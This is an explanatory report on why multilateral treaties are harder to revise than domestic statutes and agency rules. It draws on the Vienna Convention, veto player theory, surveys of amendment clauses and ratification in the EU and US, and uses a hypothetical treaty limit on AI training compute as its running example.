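# Why international treaties are harder to revise than domestic regulation

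## How a treaty, a statute and an agency rule are changed

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among three or more states, governed by international law. Governments use such treaties for matters that cross borders, such as trade, aviation, weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Domestic regulation is the law a country makes for itself. It consists mainly of statutes and agency rules. A legislature passes statutes, and an executive body, such as an aviation or environment regulator, issues agency rules under powers that a statute gives it.

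A treaty, statute or agency rule can turn out to be wrong because its drafters misjudged the facts or because the facts changed. A country can correct its own law through its own institutions, but correcting a treaty takes the agreement of many governments and then, usually, a second approval inside each country. Anthony Aust observes in *Amendment*, a chapter of his textbook on treaty law, that a multilateral treaty may have 190 or so parties and no end date, and that amending it can be as hard as negotiating the original, sometimes harder. (A party is a state, or an organisation such as the European Union, that has consented to be bound by a treaty in force.) Because treaties last a long time, they are also more likely to need amending at some point.

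### One wrong number, three routes

Suppose a rule forbids developers to train any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, is a rough indicator of how capable the model will be. Suppose also that the drafters set the limit too low, so it blocks useful medical and scientific models that pose no special danger. After a few years, most experts agree that the limit should be ten times higher. Only one number has to change, but who has to change it depends on whether it is in a treaty, a statute or an agency rule.

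An agency can change a limit set in its own rule without a vote by legislators. In the United States, officials draft a new limit, publish the proposal with their reasons, take public comments and issue a final rule. The White House reviews the more important drafts, and a company or campaign group that objects can sue. But the agency has only the powers that the statute gave it. If Congress wrote the limit into the statute itself, the agency cannot change it unless Congress also gave it the power to adjust the limit.

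Changing a limit set by statute requires a new statute. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override the veto. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government normally has a majority and controls most of the steps. Either domestic route can take years, but once it succeeds, the new limit applies to everyone the law covers, including those who opposed it.

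If the same figure is in a treaty with sixty parties, changing it usually follows the sequence set out in the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*. One party proposes an amendment, which is a formal change to the text of the treaty or its annexes (the lists and technical schedules attached to it). The secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, circulates the proposal to the other parties. Governments then negotiate a text and adopt it at a conference or a regular meeting. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone.

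Ratification comes next. Each government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, and then deposits a formal document with the depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty. (Some states call this step "acceptance" or "approval"; "ratification" covers all three here.) Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general law on this process, ratification is an act between states. A country therefore remains unbound if its parliament votes in favour but its government never deposits the document.

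The amendment enters into force, and binds the parties that consented to it, once enough parties have ratified it. The number required can change. If a treaty with sixty parties sets the threshold at two-thirds, forty must ratify. If fifteen more states join in the meantime, the threshold rises to fifty, because the UN Secretary-General, as depositary, counts the parties at the current date rather than at the date of adoption. The *Treaty Handbook* traces this practice back to at least 1973. There can be a long gap between adoption and entry into force. Governments concluded the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. Until a new treaty enters into force, governments cannot use its amendment procedure, so if they find a fault in it, they have to write a separate agreement.

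The last stage is national implementation. Most countries will have put the old limit into a statute or an agency rule of their own, so revising the treaty also requires a separate domestic revision in each of those countries.

| Stage | Agency rule | Statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Agency publishes a draft | Government or a legislator introduces a bill | A party submits a text and the secretariat circulates it |
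| Adoption | Agency issues the final rule | Legislature passes the text | Governments settle the text |
| Further consent | Usually none | Head of state signs | Each party ratifies, often after a vote in parliament |
| Entry into force | Date in the rule | Date in the statute | When enough parties have ratified |
| National implementation | None | Agencies update their rules where necessary | Each party changes its own law |
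| Who must obey | Everyone the rule covers | Everyone the statute covers | As a default, only parties that accepted the change |

A government that skipped this process and raised the limit at home would breach the treaty, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from citing its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If the drafters had instead set the limit too high, any party could adopt a stricter one for its own developers, unless the text forbade it. Each country can therefore usually repair part of a lax rule on its own, but not an over-strict one.

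### The default rules for amendment

Most modern treaties have their own amendment clauses, which override the general rules in Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention. Those rules apply where a treaty doesn't address the matter itself. They cover only the basics because the United Nations' International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafted them, found that existing amendment clauses varied too much for a comprehensive code.

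Under Article 39, parties may amend a treaty "by agreement between the parties". The Commission deliberately left out the word "all", so the phrase does not require every party to accept a change. The ordinary rules for making a treaty apply. States that draw up a text must all consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those present and voting are enough unless they choose another rule by the same majority. The amending agreement can set its own conditions for entry into force. If it sets none, it enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound.

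Article 40 also requires whoever proposes to amend a treaty for all its parties to notify every state that has consented to be bound by it. Each of those states may take part in deciding what to do about the proposal and in negotiating any amendment. The Commission acknowledged that groups of parties had commonly revised treaties without consulting the rest, but it refused to treat this practice as the law. It reasoned that a duty to perform a treaty in good faith implies a duty to consult the other parties about changing it.

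The right to take part does not give a party a veto over the text, since a two-thirds majority at a conference can adopt an amendment over its objection. Under the default rules, however, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Before the Second World War, as Aust recounts, amendment usually required unanimity. This was so hard to get that governments began letting willing states go ahead with an amendment while the old text stayed in force for the others.

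An amendment usually binds only the parties that ratify it, so two versions of one treaty can be in force at the same time. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003), a guide for treaty drafters, lists this as a drawback. For example, suppose a treaty has three parties, A, B and C, and only A and B ratify an amendment that raises the compute limit from 1 unit to 10. The limit is now 10 between A and B. It is still 1 between A and C, because under Article 30(4)(b) of the Vienna Convention the version that both states have accepted governs their dealings with each other. If a fourth state, D, joins later without stating a preference, it must follow the new version with A and B and the old one with C.

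A country can sometimes meet different treaty obligations to different parties, for example by charging one tariff on B's goods and another on C's. But it cannot treat a single training run differently for each party. Suppose A and B accept an amendment raising the limit from 1 unit to 10, and C does not. If a developer in A then uses 5 units, A has met its obligation to B but breached its obligation to C. C can therefore hold A and B to the old limit if it chooses to insist, so the amendment may not free even the states that accepted it. If the amendment instead lowers the limit from 10 units to 1, A and B can honour both versions by staying under the lower limit, while C can go on training up to 10.

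A and B might try a side agreement, which Article 41 allows within limits. Where the treaty does not provide for such agreements, it must not prohibit the deal, and the deal must not affect the other parties' rights or burdens or depart from a provision on which the purpose of the whole treaty depends. The Commission's example of an impermissible deal is one that alters the substantive terms of a disarmament treaty. If each state accepted the compute limit in return for restraint by the others, the limit looks very much like such a term, and A and B could not lift it for themselves alone.

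Treaty law also has a doctrine of "error", which is much narrower than the everyday word. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can invoke an error to invalidate its consent only if the mistake concerned a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded, and that formed an essential basis of its consent. A state that contributed to the mistake, or had warning of it, cannot rely on the article. A limit based on a poor forecast of future AI would probably not qualify. This report uses "error" and "fault" in their everyday sense, to mean a rule that works worse than an available alternative.

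### Correction time

To compare treaties with domestic law, one needs a measure that covers the whole process. Correction time is the time from when a fault in a rule is widely recognised to when a corrected rule binds those it needs to bind. It has four parts:

- from recognition to a formal proposal;
- from proposal to adoption;
- from adoption to entry into force;
- from entry into force to the day when the correction reaches everyone who matters, which includes late ratification and national implementation.

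An agency rule may enter into force within weeks of adoption, and any further delay before it takes full effect is often close to zero. For a treaty, both delays can be substantial. If the correction depends on several particular states, it has to wait for the slowest of them to ratify, however quickly the average state does.

Choosing the start and end of the measured period takes judgement. Experts rarely agree on a single day that a limit has become too low, and the definition leaves out the time it takes anyone to notice. The end point depends on which states matter for the rule. If nearly all large training runs take place in five countries, a tighter limit that fifty other parties have ratified corrects very little. If the limit is being raised, the states that matter include any that could still hold a developer's home country to the old figure.

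Any measure of how long treaties take to correct should include failed attempts. A study that timed only successful amendments, from proposal to entry into force, would make treaties look quicker to correct than they are, because it would omit the proposals that failed and the faults that nobody bothered to raise. A fault that is still uncorrected after twenty years should be recorded as taking "at least twenty years" to correct. Faults in statutes that legislators have tried and failed to repair should be recorded the same way.

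### Why an old text may still stand

A treaty that has gone thirty years without amendment may be hard to change, or it may still work well. If a treaty's limit on the compute used to train AI models still separates dangerous models from harmless ones, nobody has a reason to amend it, and its age is not evidence that the amendment procedure is difficult. Governments may also have stopped paying attention to the treaty. If developers train above the limit and no party complains, amending it would be wasted effort.

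The text alone does not distinguish these cases. Repeated proposals that win wide support and then fail suggest that a rule is hard to change. High compliance and few complaints suggest that it works, but they could also mean that governments have given up asking for changes. Open breach without protest suggests that the rule is a dead letter. A dead letter can still do harm because it remains law. Scrupulous governments keep obeying it while others do not, and any party can invoke it against another when relations sour. The same is true of old statutes, so counting amendments is a poor way to compare treaties with statutes.

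### Errors that everyone regrets and errors that pay

The limit may be too low for every party, because each has hospitals and laboratories that want the blocked models and none gains from the restriction. The obstacles are then mostly procedural. Someone has to draft the new text, get it on the agenda and get sixty governments to approve it, which can be slow even when no party opposes raising the limit. The parties may still disagree about whether to raise it from 1 unit to 5 or to 50.

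Other errors benefit some states. A state whose developers could never have reached the limit loses little from it, and may be glad that it holds back richer rivals. A state whose companies trained their largest models before the treaty took effect may benefit from the head start. These governments can admit privately that the figure makes no sense and still refuse to ratify a new one, or ask for something in return for ratifying it.

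People who benefit from a bad domestic rule lobby, sue and use whatever vetoes the constitution gives them, but if they lose, the new rule binds them. Under the default rules for treaties, a party that benefits from an error can lose the vote on the new text and still keep its rights under the old version. If every party regrets an error, the main extra difficulty of correcting it in a treaty is delay. If some parties benefit from the error, it may not be corrected until the others offer them something in return for their consent or find a way around them.

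## Unanimity, consensus and majority votes on amendments

A party that gains from a faulty rule will usually oppose correcting it. How much its opposition matters depends on the treaty's amendment clause. Some clauses let a single party block an amendment for everyone, some let that party opt out while the others go ahead, and a few bind it against its will. Political scientists have a general theory of how such rules affect the chance of change. They developed it mainly to explain domestic politics, so researchers can use it to compare treaties with national law on the same terms.

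### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the existing rule. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) uses the idea to compare political systems of every type. In Greece, a new law needs a majority in a single-chamber parliament. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president are normally all veto players. A treaty with sixty parties has sixty veto players if its amendment clause requires unanimity.

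The theory starts from the rule now in force, the status quo. Each veto player has an ideal rule and will vote for any proposal that is closer to it than the status quo is. The proposals that all the veto players would vote for make up the "winset" of the status quo. If the winset is empty, nothing can pass, and if it is small, few alternatives could replace the status quo.

Adding veto players or moving them further apart can shrink the winset. But an extra veto player whose views lie between those of two others makes no difference, because it will also favor any proposal that both of them prefer to the status quo. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". As far as voting goes, sixty like-minded states could amend a treaty more easily than three rivals. In practice, a larger membership tends to bring a wider range of views, and the theory leaves out the time it takes to consult sixty governments.

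Legislatures avoid much of this difficulty by deciding by majority. No single member of the US House of Representatives can block a bill, so Tsebelis treats its 435 members as roughly one veto player, with a position near the centre of their views. The House, the Senate and the president can still deadlock. In his account, President Clinton's health care plan failed in the 1990s because existing policy already lay between their three positions, so a large change in any direction would have left one of them worse off. The same mechanism applies to treaties, which can have dozens of veto players rather than three.

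### Five parties and one limit

Suppose the five parties to an AI treaty disagree about its limit on training compute. One wants a limit of 10²⁵ operations (1 followed by 25 zeros), two want 10²⁷ and two want 10²⁸. Each party prefers limits with exponents closer to its own, so a party that wants 10²⁷ dislikes 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ equally.

If the limit in force is 10²⁶, the party that wants 10²⁵ will vote only for a lower limit, and the other four will vote only for a higher one. The limit therefore cannot change if amendments require unanimity. If they require only four-fifths of the parties, the four can adopt any limit above 10²⁶ and below 10²⁸. A limit of 10²⁸ or more would fail because the two parties that want 10²⁷ would be no better off than at 10²⁶.

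If the drafters had set the limit at 10²⁴, which all five parties think is too low, a unanimous vote could raise it, but no higher than 10²⁶. Both 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ are one step from the ideal of the party that wants 10²⁵, so that party would vote against anything higher. In general, when every party wants to move the limit in the same direction, a unanimous change can be at most twice the gap between the current limit and the most reluctant party's ideal. At 10²⁶, four of the five parties would still want a limit at least ten times higher, and the parties would be back in the deadlock described above.

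The parties may not get even that far if the most reluctant one drafts the amendment and the others can only accept or reject it. That party will propose 10²⁵, its own ideal, and the others will accept because they prefer 10²⁵ to 10²⁴. The reluctant party will then vote against any proposal to raise the limit further.

The table shows where the limit gets stuck under three voting rules, given the same five parties.

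| Votes needed | Limits that the parties cannot change once they are in force |
|---|---|
| Five of five | Anything from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ |
| Four of five | Anything from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ |
| Three of five | Only 10²⁷ |

Under a unanimity rule, new evidence can change a treaty's limit only if it persuades the most reluctant party to accept a change. Suppose the limit in force is 10²⁶, and research persuades every party to want a limit ten times higher than it did before. The most reluctant party now wants exactly 10²⁶, so it has no reason to accept a change. If the research had persuaded every party to want a limit a hundred times higher than before, a unanimous vote could raise the limit to just under 10²⁸, although the other four parties would want 10²⁹ or 10³⁰.

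The same veto would also stop four mistaken governments from changing a sound limit, so a rule that makes errors hard to correct also makes them hard to introduce by amendment. Tsebelis argues more generally that whether stability is good depends on whether one likes the status quo.

Real governments also negotiate about more than one number. The reluctant party might accept 10²⁷ in return for money, technology or a concession on another subject. Such trades make more changes possible, but someone has to provide the compensation, and a party that expects it has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

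### Consensus and the joint-decision trap

Many treaty bodies work by consensus, which means they adopt a text without a vote if no government formally objects. This requirement is slightly weaker than strict unanimity, under which silence counts as a refusal. If a government is absent, indifferent or unwilling to object alone, the amendment can still pass. But a government willing to object openly can block an amendment under either rule.

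Majority clauses also differ in whether they require a majority of all parties or only of those present and voting. If a treaty with 60 parties requires three-quarters of all parties to vote for an amendment, the amendment needs 45 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the treaty requires three-quarters of those present and voting, and 40 parties vote, 30 votes are enough.

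Veto player theory explains why a poor rule survives. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) tried to explain why governments also keep the procedure that produces poor rules. His main example was the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. By the 1980s, its agricultural policy was producing huge surpluses. Europeans paid for them through food prices far above world levels and through taxes that financed buying, storing and disposing of the surplus. Almost everyone disliked the policy, but it continued.

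Scharpf had seen a similar pattern in West Germany. After constitutional reforms in 1969, the federal government and the *Länder* (states) jointly planned and financed university buildings, regional industrial policy and farm modernisation. In both systems, the member governments took part directly in central decisions, which in practice needed everyone's agreement. Scharpf argued that such a system keeps producing worse policies than it could unless the governments treat their task as solving a shared problem. In both cases, they mostly bargained over their separate interests instead.

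Fritz Scharpf described the result of European integration as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress". Each government preferred the existing arrangement, in which it had a veto, to either giving the centre more power or breaking up the system. The same reasoning applies to a treaty that requires unanimity for amendments. Relaxing that requirement is itself an amendment, so any party that wants to keep its veto can block the change.

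Governments sometimes agree to replace unanimity with majority voting. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, let the Community's Council of Ministers decide many questions by qualified majority, a threshold higher than a simple majority. Every member state first had to agree to give up its veto. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the Community completed its single market within five years.

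That reform made it easier to pass and correct laws under the Community's treaties by majority vote, but changing the treaties themselves still required every member state to agree. After ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, its 25 governments adopted a modest reform treaty that, according to König and Finke (2007), kept as many provisions of the existing treaty as it proposed to change. French and Dutch voters then rejected the new treaty.

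A veto can also weaken the amendments that do pass. Meyer (2014), in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, gives an example from the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. In 2010, its parties met in Kampala to adopt amendments on the crime of aggression, which in practice required consensus. Governments that wanted a weaker text won concessions, although some of them probably did not intend to ratify it. The states that did ratify therefore accepted a rule shaped partly by governments that would not be bound by it.

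In an ordinary negotiation, the willing states could have signed a treaty without the reluctant ones. At a standing conference of the parties to a treaty, no party can exclude another. The states that wanted a strong rule on aggression could have left to write a separate treaty, but they would have lost the use of the court.

### Four families of amendment clause

Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, surveyed 691 multilateral environmental agreements to find out how common these vetoes are. Almost half had their own amendment procedure. Some had more than one, typically with separate rules for the main text and the annexes, which brought the total to 491 procedures. Bélanger and Morin found 52 combinations of rules on adoption, entry into force and who is bound, and sorted nearly all of them into four families.

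An amendment clause can be classed as "veto" if one party can block an amendment for everyone, and as "majority" if no single party can. It can also be classed as "soft" if parties that do not accept the amendment can stay in the treaty under the old text, or "hard" if only one version of the treaty can remain.

| Family | How an amendment passes | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
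|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Binds nobody until every party accepts it | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Every party must allow its adoption, but it binds only those that then accept it | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | A majority adopts it, and it binds only those that accept it | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | A majority adopts it, and it binds every party that stays in the treaty | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |
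| No clause | The default rules of the Vienna Convention apply | – | 0.10 | – |

A 2013 agreement on oil spills in the Arctic has a typical hard veto clause. The parties can amend it only if they all agree in writing, and the amendment enters into force 120 days after the last party reports that it has completed its domestic procedures. The international treaty on plant genetic resources, which covers seeds and other crop material, has a soft veto clause. The parties present must adopt an amendment by consensus, two-thirds of the parties must then ratify it, and it binds only the parties that ratify it.

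The 1992 United Nations climate convention lets three-quarters of the parties voting adopt an amendment, but only after the parties have tried and failed to reach consensus. The amendment enters into force once three-quarters of all parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that have accepted it. The 2015 Paris Agreement uses the same procedure.

The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 sets an elaborate and demanding majority requirement for amendments. Timber producers as a group hold 1,000 votes, as do timber consumers, and an amendment needs a large majority in both groups. Once enough members have accepted it, the rest have 90 days to accept it or they cease to be members.

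The two veto families account for 54.2% of the procedures. Newer treaties are more likely to have an amendment clause, but Bélanger and Morin found no shift towards easier amendment procedures. The median treaty date is 1993 or 1994 in every family.

However, the 54.2% figure gives small regional agreements the same weight as global ones. Half of the treaties with a hard veto clause have eight or fewer parties, while the median treaty with a soft majority clause has 38. Large environmental treaties are therefore more likely to have a majority clause than the overall share suggests.

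### Do easier clauses cause more amendments?

Parties to treaties with soft majority clauses amended them about three times as often as parties to treaties with hard veto clauses. These figures are only correlations, and the table includes a warning against concluding that the voting rule caused the difference.

A hard veto clause makes amendment no easier than the default rules of the Vienna Convention do. It is stricter in one respect, because the default rules allow an amendment to bind only some parties. Yet governments amended treaties with hard veto clauses nearly nine times as often as treaties with no amendment clause. The voting rule cannot explain this gap. A more likely explanation is that governments include an amendment clause when they expect to need one.

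Drafters who expect frequent updates also have a reason to make updating easy. About 45% of the soft majority procedures apply only to annexes, compared with 25% in the other families. An annex might list banned chemicals or protected species, and scientists keep finding new candidates. The parties would amend these annexes more often than a treaty's basic obligations even under the same voting rules.

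A few frequently amended treaties could also raise an average a great deal. Governments have amended the 1974 convention on safety at sea 58 times, for example. *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) found that 62% of a related set of 371 environmental treaties had never been formally changed by the end of 2015.

The average number of amendments also does not rise steadily as the rules get easier. Treaties with soft veto clauses averaged fewer amendments than those with hard veto clauses, even though the soft version does not require every party to ratify. Treaties with hard majority clauses averaged about half as many amendments as those with soft majority clauses, although a majority can adopt an amendment under either. Bélanger and Morin point out that under a hard majority clause, a party that loses the vote must accept the change or leave. If the other parties value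 its membership, they may prefer not to push the amendment through.

Laurens and colleagues measured the time between formal changes to each treaty, counting both amendments and protocols (separate agreements that add to a treaty). They controlled for subject, number of signatories and how much the treaty demanded of its parties. Treaties with provisions for amendments or additions changed about twice as often as those without, and about five times as often if only amendments count. This is better evidence than a comparison of averages that having a procedure helps, though it does not isolate the effect of how strict the procedure is. Laurens and colleagues also caution that the same conditions may lead drafters to write an adaptable treaty and later lead governments to adapt it. Their controls can reduce this problem but not remove it.

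They used votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate how far apart the signatories were, and found that treaties among more divided governments changed more often. This is the opposite of what a simple reading of Tsebelis's veto player theory predicts. The number of signatories had no significant effect, which is compatible with his point about absorbed players.

Laurens and colleagues suggest that divided governments may start with a vague agreement and fill in the details later. The size of the changes could also matter. In the five-party example, unanimity allowed a small correction but ruled out a large one, and a count of amendments would record the small one as a success. General Assembly votes are also a rough guide to what governments think about fishing quotas or the design of oil tankers. The result is good reason to doubt that divided parties amend their treaties less often,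 but it does not show that they can make large changes when they need to.

### Why governments choose hard clauses

Governments keep writing strict amendment clauses even though these can make errors harder to correct. *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties* (Boockmann and Thurner, 2002) explains this choice as a trade-off. A clause that makes amendment easy lets the parties respond to new knowledge, but it also puts at risk any irreversible investments they have made to comply with the treaty.

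A 1954 convention on oil pollution at sea limited the oil that tankers could discharge and left shipowners free to decide how to comply. Its successor, adopted in 1973, required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks. An owner who has paid for those tanks cannot recover the money if governments later drop the requirement.

Irreversible spending weakens a government's position when the parties renegotiate. A state that has invested heavily needs the treaty to last, while one that has invested little can threaten to leave or stop complying unless the others make concessions. Economists call this the hold-up problem. States that foresee it will invest less. Boockmann and Thurner argue that majority voting probably makes the problem worse, because the state making the threat can set one group of parties against another.

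Even without such threats, a cautious government may fear that a majority will outvote it. Suppose the party that wants a limit of 10²⁵ joins the AI treaty when the limit is 10²⁶, cancels its own largest training project and spends heavily on inspections. If four-fifths of the parties can amend the treaty, the other four can raise the limit to almost 10²⁸ a year later, and most of that sacrifice will have been for nothing. A government that expects this may refuse to join. Negotiators may then have to choose at the outset between a treaty that is hard to correct and one without that party.

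States have reason to fear being outvoted. Ten countries, mostly whaling nations, concluded the whaling convention in 1946 to manage whale stocks for sustainable hunting. As Laurens and colleagues recount, countries with no previous interest in whaling then joined. By 1982, the convention had 37 members, and they voted to reduce the catch limits for commercial whaling to zero. A whaling state could escape the ban by objecting in time, but the treaty no longer served the purpose that state had joined for.

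Boockmann and Thurner looked for signs of this trade-off in 400 environmental texts. They could not measure irreversible investment directly, so they tested its expected effects. Annexes usually deal with narrower matters than main texts, so less is at stake and their amendment rules should be less strict. The data fit this prediction. A qualified majority could adopt amendments to 33% of main treaties, 41% of annexes and 58% of the appendices attached to annexes. But drafters might also choose easier rules for annexes because technical lists need frequent updating.

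They also expected later treaties to have stricter clauses, because obligations had become more specific and more expensive to meet, and they found that treaties had become less flexible since the 1970s. Bélanger and Morin, using a larger set of treaties and a different classification, found no trend. The trade-off plausibly explains why governments want vetoes, but there is little direct evidence for this explanation.

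A rule that is hard to change also makes promises more believable. Tsebelis notes that political scientists tend to ask whether a government can respond to new conditions, while economists tend to ask whether it can commit itself to leaving the rules alone. A state that gives up a large training run wants to know that its rivals will face the same limit in five years. A veto over amendments gives it only some assurance, because a rival may still be able to withdraw from the treaty or break it.

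Meyer describes a further use of the veto, in bargains that extend over several negotiations. Suppose a developing country agrees to protect foreign patents now in return for a promise that rich countries will cut their farm subsidies later. If separate treaties cover the two subjects, the developing country has no formal way to enforce the promise. If both go through a body that works by consensus, it can block the later agreement until the rich countries keep their word. Knowing this, it can concede more at the start. Consensus also guarantees states that expect to lose influence a voice in later decisions. Meyer acknowledges that the body may become paralysed as a result.

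Powerful states have particular reasons to prefer a veto. Bélanger and Morin found that treaties with hard veto clauses tended to have the most unequal distribution of power among their parties. Treaties that included the United States or Russia also tended to have more hard veto clauses and fewer hard majority clauses. A powerful state can usually get much of what it wants in an open negotiation, so it has little reason to accept a procedure that lets smaller states outvote it.

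China's record has a larger share of soft majority clauses, but this may be weak evidence of what China prefers. It had joined only 90 of the agreements in this part of the survey, against an average of 174 for the countries compared, and most of those it joined were large ones, where majority clauses are common anyway.

Drafters can also limit the veto to the states that matter most. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, allows a majority of its parties to adopt an amendment that binds the rest. But the majority must include the treaty's original parties, the United States, Britain and Russia (then the Soviet Union). The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI instead gives every party a veto, because an amendment enters into force only after all of them have accepted it.

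### One treaty, several versions

Soft majority clauses are a compromise between these aims. One government cannot block an amendment for the others, but joining the treaty is less risky because a government that is outvoted can keep its old obligations. Under some clauses, it must object by a deadline to keep them, a procedure called tacit acceptance. The drawback, as under the default rules, is that several versions of the treaty may be in force at once.

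The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, began with a list of 12 substances, and its parties later added others. When Bélanger and Morin checked 20 of these additions, China had accepted 11, India eight and Australia none. China and India could therefore share obligations on at most eight of the 20.

An amendment can apply less widely than the number of accepting states suggests. A treaty with sixty parties creates 1,770 pairs of states. If forty parties, or two-thirds, accept an amendment, it applies to only 780 of those pairs. The old text still governs the other 990, or 56%. The amendment would need 57 acceptances to cover nine pairs out of ten. Each further optional amendment can split the parties again, and twenty such amendments allow more than a million combinations of obligations.

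A high count of pairs does not always mean that an amendment is effective. A ban on a chemical may achieve little if the main producing states have not accepted it, even if many other states have.

Opt-outs also make it easier for governments to vote insincerely. Under a soft veto clause, a government that dislikes an amendment can block it, or let it through and never ratify it. Bélanger and Morin note that letting it through spares the government both the political consequences of a veto and the burden of complying. Other governments may then believe they have corrected an error, even though a state whose participation they need does not intend to change anything.

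Drafters can prevent this by requiring every party to accept an amendment or leave, as the timber agreement does. The approach suits international organisations, which could hardly function if their members followed different versions of the founding rules. It is otherwise rare. Of the 400 texts that Boockmann and Thurner examined, only 21 required a party to leave if it rejected an amendment. They explain that expulsion is a poor threat when outsiders benefit from a treaty anyway. A state that leaves a pollution treaty still gets the cleaner air that the other parties pay for. A state that left an AI treaty over a stricter compute limit would likewise gain from the remaining parties' restraint, and the treaty would no longer limit that state's developers.

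## National ratification of amendments

After governments adopt an amendment, each normally needs domestic approval for it. Some treaties exempt changes to an annex from this step. Other amendments can remain unratified for years even if every delegation supported them, because few treaties set a deadline for ratification and a government that never ratifies breaks no rule.

### Why amendments wait

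The foreign ministry usually starts by translating the text and asking other ministries whether national law must change. The government then drafts a bill, finds time for it in a crowded parliamentary calendar and, if parliament approves it, sends its ratification to the depositary. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) lists explanations for slow ratification from earlier research. These include organised opposition, but also changes of government, rivalry between ministries, extra spending, the need for new laws and lack of interest.

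The need for new domestic laws can delay ratification even after a legislature has approved an amendment. In 2005, the parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material extended it beyond international shipments to material and facilities inside each country. The US Senate approved the change in 2008, but the United States did not ratify it until July 2015 because Congress first had to add the necessary criminal offences to federal law.

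The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. In 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour of the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, but the treaty failed because it needed 66. An ordinary bill with 61 supporters would have passed, even against a filibuster. Senate leaders seldom schedule a vote they expect to lose, so a treaty without enough support usually stays in committee.

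Congress can also approve some international agreements by ordinary legislation, which needs only a majority, but in the House as well as the Senate. In 2010, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adopted a reform that gave emerging economies more weight in its decisions. The reform needed the consent of members holding 85% of the votes, and the United States alone held more than 15%. The other members therefore had to wait five years, until Congress approved it in December 2015.

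Lack of interest delays amendments that hardly anyone opposes. The Doha Amendment of 2012 added a second round of emission targets, for 2013 to 2020, to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. It needed 144 acceptances, according to the UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat. Only developed countries had targets, so most of the acceptances had to come from countries that had very little to do under the amendment. Nigeria supplied the last one in October 2020, hours before the deadline for it to take effect that year (Climate Home News, *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash*, 2020). The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

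### Parliaments, voters and courts in the European Union

Every member state must ratify a change to the European Union's founding treaties, so a single national rejection can stop it. In *The Necessary Complexity of Consent*, Hodson and Maher (2019) traced how the member states' approval rules changed between 1950 and 2016. The six founding states approved the first Community treaty, signed in 1951, by simple majority in each of ten parliamentary chambers. No country held a referendum, and no court reviewed the treaty in advance.

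By 2016, the European Union had 28 members, and a major treaty change had to pass 44 parliamentary chambers. Several countries required majorities of three-fifths or more, and Sweden required three-quarters. A referendum was possible or probable in 22 countries, and courts or similar bodies in 18 could review a treaty before ratification. In Belgium, five regional parliaments also had a say. In 2010 and 2011, four treaty revisions set off 105 separate national procedures.

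Some of these hurdles stop treaties much more often than others. The last European integration treaty that a national parliament rejected was a plan for a common European army, which the French National Assembly voted down in 1954. The closest a parliament has come to doing so since was in Britain in 1993, when opponents of the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, proposed more than 600 amendments to the bill implementing it, but the bill passed.

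Courts have mostly delayed ratification. The Lisbon Treaty of 2007 faced seven court challenges in several countries but still entered into force. A judgment can also change how a country ratifies treaties. In 1987, Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not ratify the Single European Act without amending the constitution, which requires a referendum. Voters approved the Act easily. Irish governments then held referendums on later major treaties to avoid similar lawsuits, and voters rejected two of those treaties.

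Referendums carry the greatest risk, but a rejection is often temporary. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and Irish voters later rejected the Nice and Lisbon treaties. Each time, the other governments kept the text unchanged and offered the country exceptions or assurances, and voters approved the treaty in a second referendum. The French and Dutch votes against the proposed European constitution in 2005 ended that treaty, although governments put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty.

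Hodson and Maher also counted changes to the treaties article by article. The rate of change fell as referendums became more prominent, but not as courts became more involved. The link with referendums may not be entirely causal, since the treaties were also getting longer and the Union was gaining members. But it is consistent with the idea that governments drop proposals they expect voters to reject. Those proposals would not appear in a count of lost referendums.

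Many scholars and politicians conclude that the Union should relax its ratification rules. Hervé Bribosia asks whether a few hundred thousand people should be able to block a reform that the representatives of 500 million want. Hodson and Maher answer that they should, at least where legitimacy is the main concern, because states have to consent to the treaties that bind them. They would make it harder for governments to work around a rejection. On this view, some of the delay comes from letting parliaments and voters make a real decision, and a faster procedure would take part of that decision away from them.

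### Telling refusal from delay

The depositary's list of ratifications does not show whether a missing country still intends to ratify or has decided never to. The difference matters most when an amendment needs ratification by every party, because a slow country then only delays the amendment, while a refusal defeats it.

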